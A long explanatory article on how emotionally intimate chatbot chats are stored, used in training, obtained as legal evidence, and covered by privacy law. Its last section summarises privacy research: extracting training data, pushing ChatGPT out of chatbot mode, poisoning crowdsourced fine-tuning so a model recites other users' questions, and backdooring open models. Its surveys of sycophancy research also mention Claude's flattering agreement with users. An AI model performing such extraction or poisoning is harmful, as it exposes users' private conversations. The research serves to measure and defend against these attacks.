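# Emotionally intimate chatbot conversations as training data and as legal evidence

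## From private message to stored record

People use chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude to draft emails and fix code, and some also use them to talk about suicidal thoughts, an abusive partner, a diagnosis or a failing marriage. These conversations can feel like writing in a diary, but the company that runs the chatbot stores a copy.

The chat log is the stored copy of the user's messages and the chatbot's replies, along with account data and timestamps. The company can use it for post-training, which turns a model that only predicts text into an assistant. The police or the opposing party in a lawsuit can also obtain it as evidence.

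### The path of a message

When an adult with a personal ChatGPT account types that they have been thinking about hurting themselves, their phone sends the text to a data center, where the model generates a reply. Encryption can hide the text from outsiders on the way, but not from OpenAI, whose servers have to process it to answer. The messaging app Signal cannot see what its users write, but *Your boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations*, by Washington Post journalists in the Daily Herald, found no equivalent for AI.

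The exchange then stays in the account until the user deletes it (storage periods differ for other companies and account types). OpenAI keeps content on its own systems and those of its service providers, in the US and elsewhere, and may send selected portions to outside firms for annotation (labeling by people) and safety work. The same help page asks users not to enter sensitive information that they would not want reviewed or used, but someone in a crisis is unlikely to have read it.

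Software also screens the conversation. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists classifiers (programs that sort text into categories), reasoning models and blocklists among the company's tools. A message about self-harm should lead ChatGPT to show a crisis line and encourage the user to contact someone they trust. It may also produce a second record. Since May 2026, according to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), a separate model has written "safety summaries", short notes on earlier risky conversations that ChatGPT can draw on in later ones. OpenAI keeps them for "a limited time", which it does not specify in days. In its own tests the notes averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some presumably contain errors about the user.

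Whether a person reads the message depends partly on what the user has set up. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets adults name one friend or relative for the company to alert. If the software detects talk of self-harm that looks serious, ChatGPT tells the user that an alert may follow. A small team of trained reviewers then looks at the situation, ideally within an hour, and decides whether to send the alert. The contact learns that self-harm came up in a worrying way but gets no transcript. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's can receive similar alerts.

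How well this works is less clear. Chakarian (2026), in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, covered a report that the alerts for teenagers had failed. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it has to review, and one worker, Sarah, who felt that she read people's diaries for a living. So a stranger may read a user's message and help may still come late.

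When a user threatens other people, reviewers can ban the account, and OpenAI notifies the police if it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. Its April 2026 statement likewise mentions the police only in connection with harm to others.

Staff and contractors can also open a log for more routine reasons. OpenAI lists customer support, security incidents, legal matters and, unless the user has opted out, improving its models.

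If a user deletes a conversation, OpenAI removes it from its systems within 30 days. The company keeps chats that it has to retain for security or legal reasons, and chats that it has already de-identified by removing names and other direct identifiers and unlinking them from the account. A "temporary chat" doesn't appear in the user's history and isn't used for training, though OpenAI may still keep a copy for up to 30 days.

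### How chats enter post-training

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn in two stages, pre-training and post-training (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025, *How People Use ChatGPT*). During pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. The resulting model can continue a sentence but has no particular tendency to be helpful. Post-training, which usually combines several methods, gives it that tendency.

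The simplest training method uses example conversations. Someone writes a prompt and an ideal answer, and training adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, to make that answer more likely. More than 170 clinicians took part in the work behind OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), writing some of the ideal responses for conversations about mental health and rating the safety of the model's own responses.

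The second method also uses ratings. Nobody can rate every answer a model might give, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to score answers by predicting what raters would prefer. In the standard version, developers fit the scores so that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B equals 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. If the scores are equal, raters should be evenly split, and if A leads by two points, about 88% should prefer A. The chatbot then produces many answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the chatbot's weights toward the answers that score well, which is a form of reinforcement learning. The weakness of this method is that the chatbot learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, and the reward model is only as good as the ratings. Even OpenAI's clinicians agreed with one another on just 71% to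 77% of the answers they judged.

Real conversations can enter training at several points, most broadly through the default setting for personal accounts. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains that ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations unless they opt out, and that an opt-out covers only new conversations. OpenAI doesn't train on conversations from business accounts unless the organization agrees. It says that it takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training data, but it doesn't specify whether a given chat serves as an example to imitate, a prompt for practice or something else.

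When a user taps thumbs up or thumbs down, the whole conversation may also go into training, even if that user has opted out. Someone who has written for an hour about a dead parent and rates one kind reply may not realize they are submitting the whole conversation. Anthropic similarly stores the entire related conversation when someone gives feedback, according to its *Is my data used for model training*.

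A chat can also shape a model without its text entering the training set. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes an example. Using automated tools, its researchers found that Claude was sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with the user, in 25% of conversations about relationships, compared with 9% of personal-guidance conversations overall. They identified triggers, such as users pushing back or giving a flood of one-sided detail, and created invented training conversations based on those patterns. Claude wrote two answers to each, and another copy of Claude graded them. To test the new models, the researchers took real conversations that people had shared through the feedback button and had the model continue from a point where an older version had already given in. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic in relationship conversations about half as often as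 its predecessor, though the researchers could not say how much of the drop came from the new data.

The best argument for letting companies learn from such chats is that a model trained without seeing how distressed people write will probably answer them badly. After the clinicians' work, OpenAI estimated that the rate of replies falling short of its own standard in conversations about suicide and self-harm had dropped by 65%. The company measured this itself, but the effect is large. Consent is the harder problem, because the people whose chats are most useful for this purpose are often in no state to think about data settings.

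### How common intimate use is

Published estimates run from about 2% to nearly a third. Much of the spread comes from what the researchers counted: messages, conversations or people.

Chatterji and colleagues sampled about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 onward and took one message from each. A model sorted the messages into 24 categories, using up to ten earlier messages as context, and no researcher read them. Only 1.9% fell under relationships and personal reflection. Users sent 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so that share would be about 50 million a day.

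The 1.9% probably understates intimate use. A question about an illness would go under health, and a letter to an estranged wife under personal writing. Chatterji and colleagues also left out minors, users who had opted out of training, and deleted conversations. People with something painful to hide seem more likely to opt out or delete their conversations.

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) used a random sample of conversations from free and paid personal accounts, 4,459,238 according to its appendix. Software identified the 2.9% in which people came with emotional or psychological needs. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5%. Claude's users are adults who mostly come for work, and the researchers warned that products built for companionship may look very different.

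Anthropic's 2026 study found that people sought personal guidance in about 6% of roughly 639,000 conversations from March and April of that year. The newer definition includes career and money questions, which together made up 37% of the guidance conversations, and the newer sample counts each user once, so the higher figure does not show that the share doubled.

The Washington Post got a higher figure from a more unusual sample. Its reporters collected 47,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations that users had made into shareable links and the Internet Archive, a public library of web pages, had preserved. They classified 500 by hand and 2,000 with AI. About one in ten showed people talking about their emotions, according to a summary on Slashdot. People choose which chats to share, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary use. The collection does show what personal details can end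 up in a log. It contained more than 550 different email addresses, and one man who asked for help with a letter about seeing his children had included names and places.

Counting people rather than messages can give a higher figure, because a person's messages from one bad night may be only a handful among hundreds. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people using ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking. With the 700 million weekly users that Chatterji and colleagues reported for July 2025, 0.15% is about a million people a week. OpenAI cautions that such conversations are hard to detect, that its tools also flag some harmless ones, and that the numbers may change substantially.

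Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reports a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with mental health. Among users in severe psychological distress, it was almost half. Dolan (2026), in *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support*, reports that only 2.7% of more than 24,000 secondary school students in England did so. That percentage isn't directly comparable with Gawel's because it includes students who never use a chatbot. Of the roughly 650 students who did use one for support, nearly all were also getting help from friends, family or professionals, and around two-thirds still wanted more help.

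### Legal routes to a stored chat

Chats that reach US courts often come from the user's own device. The Post's reporters found a dozen instances over two years in which public court records cited chatbot transcripts, and in many of them the police or an opposing party had found the transcript by searching the user's device. A Missouri man had let an officer search his phone without a warrant. In a Michigan case described in the Daily Herald piece, the defendant's lawyer volunteered the devices.

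The other source of these conversations is the company that runs the chatbot. In a criminal investigation, the strongest tool is a warrant, a judge's authorization to search a place or seize records. To get one, police must show probable cause, meaning good reason to expect evidence of a crime there. A subpoena, a legal demand to hand over documents or testify, usually requires less proof, and a lawyer or prosecutor can often issue one without a judge approving it first. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they comply with valid subpoenas.

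The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches. Under the third-party doctrine, information that a person voluntarily gives to a company loses much of that protection. Police normally need a warrant to take a paper diary from a bedroom drawer, but the Constitution may not require one for the same words on a company's server.

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 limits when certain online services may disclose users' communications and sets out what legal process the government needs to get them. It generally bars those services from giving the contents to private parties without the user's consent. Litigants dispute whether the Act covers ChatGPT.

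During discovery in a civil lawsuit, each side must hand over relevant material, which can include a person's own chats, however embarrassing. A party can also subpoena a company that is not involved in the dispute. If potential evidence might be lost, a judge can issue a preservation order, which forbids deleting it. The order overrides a company's usual deletion schedule, so a chat that the user deleted can be kept beyond the 30 days.

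Sealing keeps a court document out of the public record, but the judge and usually the opposing side still read it.

Legal privilege keeps certain confidential communications, such as those with a lawyer or therapist, out of evidence. It applies only if the communication was confidential, and a person who shares it with an outsider can lose the protection. A chatbot is neither a lawyer nor a therapist, and its users have accepted terms that allow the company's staff to read their messages in some circumstances.

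## Anthropic's 2025 terms: consent to training and five-year storage

In its first years, Anthropic trained its models on ordinary users' chats with Claude only in limited cases. In an earlier version of its *Privacy Policy*, the company wrote, "We will not use your Inputs or Outputs to train our models", with exceptions for chats that its safety systems had flagged or users had reported. Users could also volunteer their chats. On August 28, 2025, Anthropic announced that it would train on personal chats unless the user refused, and that it would keep data from users who allowed this for up to five years, rather than the previous 30 days.

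### What users agreed to

Existing users saw a pop-up titled "Updates to Consumer Terms and Policies", according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025). It had a switch labelled "You can help improve Claude", which was on by default, so users had to turn it off to keep their chats out of training. A report from The Verge, copied on TechYes, describes a large "Accept" button and a "Not now" option. Someone who opened the app upset and wanting to talk could agree to both the new terms and training with one tap on "Accept".

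Users could select "Not now" to put off the choice for a few weeks. Anthropic first set a deadline of September 28, then moved it to October 8. After that date, existing users had to choose a setting to keep using Claude. New users choose when they sign up.

Anthropic described these changes as giving users a choice, but they already had one. In *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, written for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes in online terms, Wheeler (2025) noted that users previously had to turn training on and now had to turn it off. People who never look at the settings are therefore now included by default.

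Anthropic said in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) that the change would make detection of harmful content more accurate and improve its models' coding, analysis and reasoning. When TechCrunch asked what had prompted the change, the company referred it to that announcement (Loizos, 2025, *Anthropic users face a new choice*).

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), in effect since October 8 of that year, allow the company to use "Materials", meaning both what the user types and what Claude replies, for "training our models, unless you opt out of training through your account settings". The opt-out has exceptions: "Even if you opt out, we will use Materials for model training" if the user gives feedback or the safety systems flag the chat. Anthropic has since revised its separate privacy policy several times, most recently in September 2026, when it mainly changed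 the part for South Korea. The training rule remained, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Privacy Policy*, an automated summary from a service that monitors companies' terms.

The 2025 change covers the Free plan and the paid Pro and Max plans, including Claude Code sessions from those accounts. Claude for Work, Claude for Government and Claude for Education are exempt, as is the API, which other companies use to build Claude into their products. A student's conversations are therefore exempt on a university's Claude for Education account but not on a personal account.

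If someone signs up with an employer's email address, Anthropic may link the account to the employer's, and an administrator may then have access to the chats. For a person writing about a drinking problem, that could well be worse than having the chats used for training.

### How long a chat lasts

The 30-day figure in the current version of Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* is the time the company takes to clear a chat from its back-end systems after the user deletes it. The chat disappears from the user's history immediately. Chats that nobody deletes stay in the history.

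If the user allows training, Anthropic may also keep the data in its training systems "in a de-identified format for up to 5 years". An October 2025 copy of the page gave the same five-year limit without the words about de-identification. The new wording is better for users, but de-identified data still contains the story itself, such as an account of the night someone's husband hit them.

The five-year storage period applies only to chats that users start or resume after turning the setting on. Adding one line to an old conversation about a divorce therefore brings it under the new terms.

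Users can keep a chat out of future training by deleting it, or keep all their chats out, old and new, by turning off the setting. OpenAI's opt-out, by contrast, covers only new conversations. Neither step affects a training run already under way or a finished model. Anthropic doesn't say on the page whether deleting a chat also destroys the de-identified copy, which would require some way of tracing that copy back to the chat. Anthropic doesn't train on incognito chats, even when the setting is on.

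Other periods apply whatever the user chooses:

- Anthropic keeps a chat for up to two years if its automated systems flag it as breaking the usage policy, and keeps the safety scores for up to seven.
- It keeps feedback, including the related conversation, for five years.
- It may keep any chat longer if the law requires it, or to resolve a dispute.
- Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has kept everything users send to its most powerful class of models, and everything those models reply, for 30 days for safety purposes on every platform that offers them.

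For people in distress, the rule on flagged chats may matter more than the opt-out switch. The software that flags chats makes mistakes, and Anthropic's announcement promised that training on chats would make its systems "less likely to flag harmless conversations". A long, graphic account of abuse or self-harm seems likely to be flagged, though it's unclear how often that happens. A comparison by ConductAtlas shows that in July 2026 Anthropic widened the rule's wording, which had covered content that may violate its usage policy, to include "harmful content" as well. The company separates a flagged chat from the user's ID before training its safety models on it, but it may reconnect the two to enforce its rules. So if a person opts out but the software flags their description of an assault, Anthropic can still store that description for two years and use it in training.

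### How other companies compare

Anthropic's change brought it into line with its competitors. The table's entries for Anthropic and OpenAI come from the companies' own pages. Those for Google and Meta come from *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which is based on policies read in May 2025, so details may have changed.

| Company | Trains on personal chats by default | How long it keeps chats | Deletion and longer storage |
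|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, with an opt-out | Until the user deletes them; for training, up to five years in de-identified form | Clears deleted chats within 30 days; keeps flagged chats for up to two years and feedback for five |
| OpenAI | Yes, with an opt-out | Until the user deletes them | Clears deleted chats within 30 days, except those it has de-identified or must keep for legal or security reasons |
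| Google (May 2025) | Yes | 18 months, which the user can change to three or 36 | Keeps chats that human reviewers have read for three years, detached from the account |
| Meta (May 2025) | Yes, with no clear way to refuse | No fixed limit | Keeps information "as long as we need it" for its products, its legal duties and its own or others' interests |

It is unclear how a Google user could opt out of training. King and colleagues list an opt-out for Google in one table, but their text says Google offered no clear way to do so. Google offered temporary chats, which it kept for three days and did not train on.

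The best comparison for xAI is Christakis's *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (2026). Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, examined ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, xAI's Grok and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. According to the International Association of Privacy Professionals' summary, *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, every major provider now trains on consumers' chats by default but lets them opt out. Switching from Claude to another major chatbot therefore doesn't avoid that default.

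Meta also uses chats for advertising. In October 2025 it announced that from December 16 it would use people's conversations with its AI to choose the posts and ads they see, though not at first in the EU, the UK or South Korea. Meta said it would not use conversations about health, sexual orientation, religion, politics and a few other sensitive topics to show ads, but the list did not include divorce, debt or loneliness. Anthropic, by contrast, repeated in the July 2026 entry of its *Updates to our Privacy Policy* that Claude has no ads and that the company doesn't sell users' data.

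### What the Stanford study found

King and colleagues at Stanford University studied what companies tell people about how their chats are used. They chose six US developers that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. By some estimates, the six have nearly 90% of the US chatbot market. The researchers started from each company's main privacy policy, followed the links, and opened an account with each chatbot to find out which documents a new user would see. They coded the resulting 28 documents by hand, and a second team member checked each person's coding. Most of their categories came from the California Consumer Privacy Act, the strongest state privacy law in the US.

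All six companies appeared to train on chats by default. The evidence for Amazon is weaker, because its written policies did not mention the subject and the researchers relied on a notice inside its Nova chatbot. Business customers' data stayed out of training unless they agreed to include it. Four of the six companies also appeared to train on children's chats, which raises the question of parental consent.

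Only Microsoft described removing names, contact details and sensitive personal data from chats before training. Much of the information was scattered. The researchers had to read six documents for OpenAI alone, so someone who read only the main privacy policy would have missed some of it.

The study covers what companies write, which may differ from what they do. King and colleagues treated phrases like "may use" as a yes unless the company explicitly ruled the practice out. This reading seems reasonable for a user deciding what to type, but it could overstate how much training happens. The researchers also acknowledge that a company might filter chats carefully without mentioning it.

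The paper includes one piece of evidence about actual practice, from Business Insider's interviews with contract workers who reviewed chats for Meta. The workers said they routinely saw information that identified users, and the reporters identified at least one person from the chats the workers shared.

Anthropic's reversal came just before publication, and the researchers took it into account. The companies do not seem to have become much more transparent since then. In a later interview with Healthcare Brew, King said there was very little transparency about how AI companies handle health data. IAPP, summarizing the Christakis study, also describes a problem of opacity and says the findings do not reveal widespread abuse.

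### Is it valid consent?

Whether the training switch can legally start in the "on" position depends largely on where the user lives. The US has no general federal privacy law. California's privacy act gives people rights over sensitive information, including the right to limit its use, but it doesn't prohibit companies from collecting it. For most Americans, the default setting is more a question of fairness than of legality. Accepting the terms can still weaken a user's claim that their chats are confidential, since Judge Jed Rakoff cited Anthropic's earlier policy when he refused to treat a defendant's chats that way.

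European law is stricter. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the regulation's preamble rules out pre-ticked boxes. The EU's Court of Justice applied this in 2019 to Planet49, a company that ran an online lottery. The entry page had a pre-ticked box allowing cookies, and the court held that players did not consent to the cookies by pressing the button to take part. Anthropic's pop-up closely resembles this design.

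Anthropic can reasonably argue that consent to training is "freely given". PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts* quotes the lawyer Tanya Chib, who was discussing a different part of the policy, as saying that consent only counts if refusing carries no penalty. Refusing training appears to carry none, because people who turn the switch off can still use Claude.

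The companies reply more broadly that they don't need consent for most of this. Every company in the Stanford study that mentioned the GDPR relied on "legitimate interest", which lets a business use personal data without asking as long as people's rights don't outweigh its reasons. On that basis, an opt-out makes sense as a way for users to object, and it may be good enough for chats about non-sensitive subjects such as spreadsheets.

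The case for relying on legitimate interest looks much weaker for intimate chats. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing data about a person's health, sex life or sexual orientation, among other things, unless a specific exception applies. Explicit consent for a stated purpose is one exception, but legitimate interest is not. In a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority, the Court of Justice added that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, the prohibition covers the whole set if it contains even one sensitive item. Chat logs usually mix the two kinds of data in this way.

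ConductAtlas's copy of Anthropic's July 2026 policy lists scientific research, consent and legitimate interests as legal grounds for model training, but doesn't make clear which of them would cover someone's typed account of a miscarriage. Article 9 has a separate exception for research, with conditions.

Anthropic asks for consent when a user links a health app to Claude, and the user can withdraw it in the settings. It has a separate health data policy for people who do this in US states with health data laws. But if the user types a diagnosis into a chat instead of sharing it through the app, the general default applies. It's hard to see why it should matter so much how Anthropic receives the diagnosis.

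People agree once, perhaps while looking for a recipe, and the agreement covers whatever they type two years later during a breakdown. King and colleagues argue that people reveal more in conversation than in a search box. Someone who got HIV from injecting drugs, for example, is likely to disclose both the diagnosis and its cause in a chat. Asked in a Stanford news article (2025) whether chatbot users should worry about their privacy, King answered "Absolutely yes".

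Anthropic responds that it uses automated tools to filter or obscure sensitive data. These tools probably work well for phone numbers and less well for a life story, and experiments are needed to determine whether filtered text can still leak from a trained model. The company also argues that training on chats improves its safety systems, which is plausible and would benefit distressed users, among others. But Anthropic trained Claude on invented conversations in its work on sycophancy, which suggests that real chats aren't always necessary.

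Friends and relatives are in a worse position, because nobody asks for their consent. Under Anthropic's terms, the user promises to have "all rights, licenses, and permissions" for what they type, and agrees to cover the company's losses if they break the terms. This protects Anthropic but does very little for the people users write about. Read literally, the clause means that a woman asking how to help her sister after an overdose should get her sister's permission first. Almost no one will do this, and it would be bad if they tried.

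The sister has some rights on paper under Anthropic's "Non-User Privacy Policy," which covers people without accounts whose information appears in the company's data. To use those rights, she would have to know that the chat exists, and Anthropic warns that rights over its training data are limited and that such requests are complex to handle. The company also trains its models not to repeat personal information they may have picked up. This helps protect her information from other users, but she still hasn't given permission for its use.

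A user who withdraws consent can stop future training on their chats, but Anthropic won't remove those chats from a model it has already trained. The GDPR doesn't clearly forbid this, since withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier use unlawful. Removal would also be hard because, as King and colleagues note, it's practically impossible to isolate the effect of one piece of training data on a model.

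As a cruder remedy, the US Federal Trade Commission has made three companies that misused personal information delete both the data and the algorithms they had built with it. By the time of the Stanford study, it had not done this to a large chatbot developer, and deleting a model used by hundreds of millions of people because some of them withdrew consent would be drastic. In practice, users can keep their conversations out of a model only by refusing before it is trained.

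## Extraction experiments: what a trained model can reveal

Training on a chat slightly adjusts an enormous number of weights in the model, but doesn't store a copy that someone could open like a file. Most training examples can't be recovered from the model afterward. Some can, and researchers have been measuring how many since at least 2018.

### Measuring what a model has kept

Memorization means that a model has stored particular training text closely enough to reproduce it. Extraction means recovering such text by querying the model. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) gave a model the opening of a passage from its training data and had it continue by always choosing the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word). They counted the passage as extractable only if the continuation matched the original exactly.

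Membership inference means determining whether a given record was in a model's training data. It recovers no text, but it can still do harm. If a charity trained a model only on messages to its suicide helpline, showing that someone's message was in the training data would reveal that they had contacted the helpline.

This attack works on large models, though not very well. Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested one of the best versions on models with up to a billion weights. In practical settings, it scored a random training record above a random outside record less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. *Towards Privacy-aware Mental Health AI Models* (2025) notes that small mental health datasets contain more rare records, which leak more, so these datasets are probably easier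 targets.

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, introduced a way to measure memorization of a single secret, which they called exposure. They planted a random secret in the training data, trained the model, and then ranked every possible secret of the same format by how likely the model made it:

exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the true secret)

If the secret is a six-digit number, there are 1,000,000 possibilities, and log₂ of 1,000,000 is about 19.9. If the true number ranks first, exposure is 19.9 − 0 = 19.9 bits, the maximum, and an attacker would guess it on the first try. If it ranks 1,000th, exposure is 19.9 − 10 ≈ 10 bits, and the attacker would need up to a thousand guesses. A number the model has never seen would typically rank near the middle of the list, with an exposure of about 1 bit.

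The measure works well for phone numbers but less well for confessions, because nobody can list all the confessions a person might have made. Researchers avoid this problem by planting random sentences in the training data.

The most relevant test in that paper used Google's Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish a sentence in an email and was trained on the private emails of millions of users. The researchers inserted random phrases between one and 10,000 times into training data of about a billion sequences. Even after 10,000 insertions, exposure reached only 10, far too low to extract the phrase. They found no sign of memorization when a phrase made up about one in a billion sequences. That is reassuring for someone who tells a chatbot something once, although Smart Compose was a much smaller and older kind of model than today's chatbots.

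### Early attacks on pre-training data

*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) describes the first extraction attack on a large language model, OpenAI's GPT-2. The researchers had the model generate a lot of text and picked out passages to which it assigned an unusually high probability compared with a reference model. Of 1,800 candidates, more than 600 were word-for-word copies of training text. One passage gave a person's full name, address, email, phone and fax numbers. The training text came from the public web, so the attack didn't expose any secrets, but it showed that a model could memorize text that appeared in only one document.

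The 2022 study then measured what makes memorization worse, using models with up to 6 billion weights and a public training set.

- **Size.** Making a model ten times larger raised the share of extractable passages by 19 percentage points.
- **Repetition.** Models rarely reproduced passages that appeared only a few times, and did so far more often when a passage appeared hundreds of times.
- **Prompt length.** With 50 tokens of the original as a prompt, the largest model completed 33% of the passages. With 450 tokens it completed 65%.

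The researchers deliberately chose a sample full of repeated text, so these percentages are much higher than for ordinary text. The largest model had memorized at least 1% of its whole training set. Because longer prompts extract more memorized text, a private story is easiest to extract for someone who already has most of it.

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to push ChatGPT out of its chatbot behavior, after which it sometimes produced raw training text. Chatbots had seemed less likely to do this because post-training teaches them to answer questions instead of continuing passages. According to a summary in *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), the method made ChatGPT produce training text 150 times as often as in normal use. The recovered text came from pre-training, not from users' chats.

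The paper also shows the risk of judging a model safe because attacks on it have failed. The 2020 study found about 600 memorized examples in GPT-2 by checking candidates by hand. The 2023 search of the same model found 165,628 different 50-token passages.

### Recovering post-training data

People's chatbot conversations enter a model mainly in post-training, so the experiments from 2025 and 2026 matter more here. Many involve fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. None of the experiments described below used chatbot customers' private chats. Companies don't publish those, so researchers who study intimate conversations often need substitutes. For example, *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) examines whether invented conversations can stand in for real ones.

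*Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on OLMo 2 13B, a model whose developers have published its training data. In post-training, chat models learn to recognize hidden markers that show where a user's turn begins. The researchers gave the model only these opening markers and let it write what came next, repeating this a million times. They then searched the 939,000 examples from the first stage of post-training for the closest match to each output.

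When the researchers compared exact wording, they found almost no memorization. They found many more matches with software that compares meaning, using a cutoff of 0.95 on a scale where 1 is identical. They estimate that comparing wording missed at least nine-tenths of the extractable data. They also trained a smaller model on about 930,000 of the extracted examples. It did about as well on most benchmarks as a model trained on the original data, but clearly worse on following instructions.

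They also recovered reinforcement learning data from Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained on maths problems, which reproduced some of its training questions word for word. This was surprising because reinforcement learning doesn't directly teach a model to repeat its prompts. A company might use chats as practice prompts instead of examples to imitate, but the model may still reveal them.

The examples in the paper are mostly maths, however, and reproducing the meaning of training data without the exact details threatens privacy less than trade secrets. A maths problem with different numbers is still useful to a competitor, but a story about an overdose with a different name, town and drug probably doesn't expose anyone. The attack also requires control over the hidden markers, which users of ChatGPT or Claude don't normally have.

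#### Looking up a particular person

Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, tested a situation closer to what a chatbot user would worry about. They took real medical and legal questions from Reddit, gave the askers invented identities, and used a model to extend each question into a longer conversation. In the added turns, the user might ask for help with an email to a doctor, so that the reply contained personal details. They then fine-tuned models on these conversations and tried to recover a given person's city, email address and date of birth.

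The attack builds many complete answers and compares how likely each one is with and without information about the person. This prevents New York, for example, from ranking first just because it is a common city. The table gives the share of cases in the medical data where the right answer was among the attack's 50 best guesses, before and after fine-tuning.

| Model and what the attacker knows | City | Email address | Date of birth |
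|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, name only | 11.1% → 15.7% | 7.9% → 15.9% | 0% → 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, name and the whole record without identifiers | 8.0% → 22.6% | 9.0% → 20.8% | 0% → 2.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, name only | 2.9% → 8.1% | 5.5% → 13.2% | Not tested |

The difference between the two figures is what the model learned from the conversations. It is real but modest, and the attacker would still have to work out which of the 50 guesses was right. Email addresses can be partly guessed from names, while dates of birth, which can't be, hardly leaked. Larger models leaked more. Fine-tuning raised the share of email addresses found in the top five guesses by about 5 percentage points for a model with 7 billion weights and about 14 points for one with 14 billion.

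The Gemini result shows that the attack also works on a commercial model that outsiders can only query, if the company reveals the probability the model assigns to each word. The researchers did not test whether prompting the model with only a person's name would reveal that person's illness or legal trouble, which is what a distressed user would fear most.

#### Real hospital letters

In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) used real records, including 26,306 discharge letters from a Munich hospital. They trained Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model, to write a patient's follow-up plan from the rest of the letter. Names appeared only in the input, not in the plans the model learned to write. Similarly, when a company trains a chatbot only on its replies, users' messages serve only as input, though a sympathetic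 reply will often repeat part of what the user said.

The researchers then gave the model the 50 tokens before a name and checked whether its most likely continuation was the name. Across five training runs, it got between zero and two names right. The untrained version, which had never seen the letters, got one. When they also supplied the name's first letter, the trained model got about 14 different names right and the untrained one got 15. Most of these were lucky guesses at common names.

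Some of their more elaborate prompts produced tens of thousands of names that were somewhere in the letters, but the untrained model produced about as many. Repetition mattered less than in the 2022 study and explained under a quarter of the variation in how often a name appeared in the output.

#### Attackers who can influence the training

When a company trains a model on its users' chats, malicious users can contribute to the training data. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) simulates a user who contributes a few conversations that teach the model to recite a question when asked for one on a given topic. The model then also recites questions that other people wrote.

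With 50 planted examples among roughly 5,000 real ones, the share of other users' questions the researchers could recover almost word for word rose from 2.4% to 8.8% for Qwen2.5-14B. For Llama-3.1-8B, on a different dataset, it rose from 1.9% to 5.9%. The attacker needed only the model's ordinary text output, and the best filter the researchers tried missed most of the planted examples.

The experiment used maths and coding problems. A major chatbot learns from far more than 5,000 conversations, and it is unclear whether an attacker would have to supply 1% of those or only a fixed number. Still, this attack best fits a company that trains on users' conversations by default, because anyone with an account can contribute training data.

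Businesses that fine-tune someone else's open model to build a counseling app also risk exposing their fine-tuning data to the model's maker. According to *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025), the maker can hide a backdoor in the model and later extract that data just by querying the finished app.

#### Memories that come back

Text that an attacker can't extract today may become extractable after more training. In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) taught six small models pairs of names and email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of a bankrupt company's emails. They trained the models on Wikipedia text until the models recalled fewer of the pairs. They then had each model guess addresses, kept the guesses it gave the highest probability, and fine-tuned it on those.

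Recall of the real addresses rose by 6 to 21 percentage points, although the researchers had supplied no correct ones. In one comparison, the extra training raised recall from 42% to 63% in a model that had seen the pairs, but had no effect on a matched model that hadn't. The method was much less effective when the pairs were random strings. An attacker must also be able to fine-tune the model, which for most commercial chatbots is possible only in limited ways, if at all.

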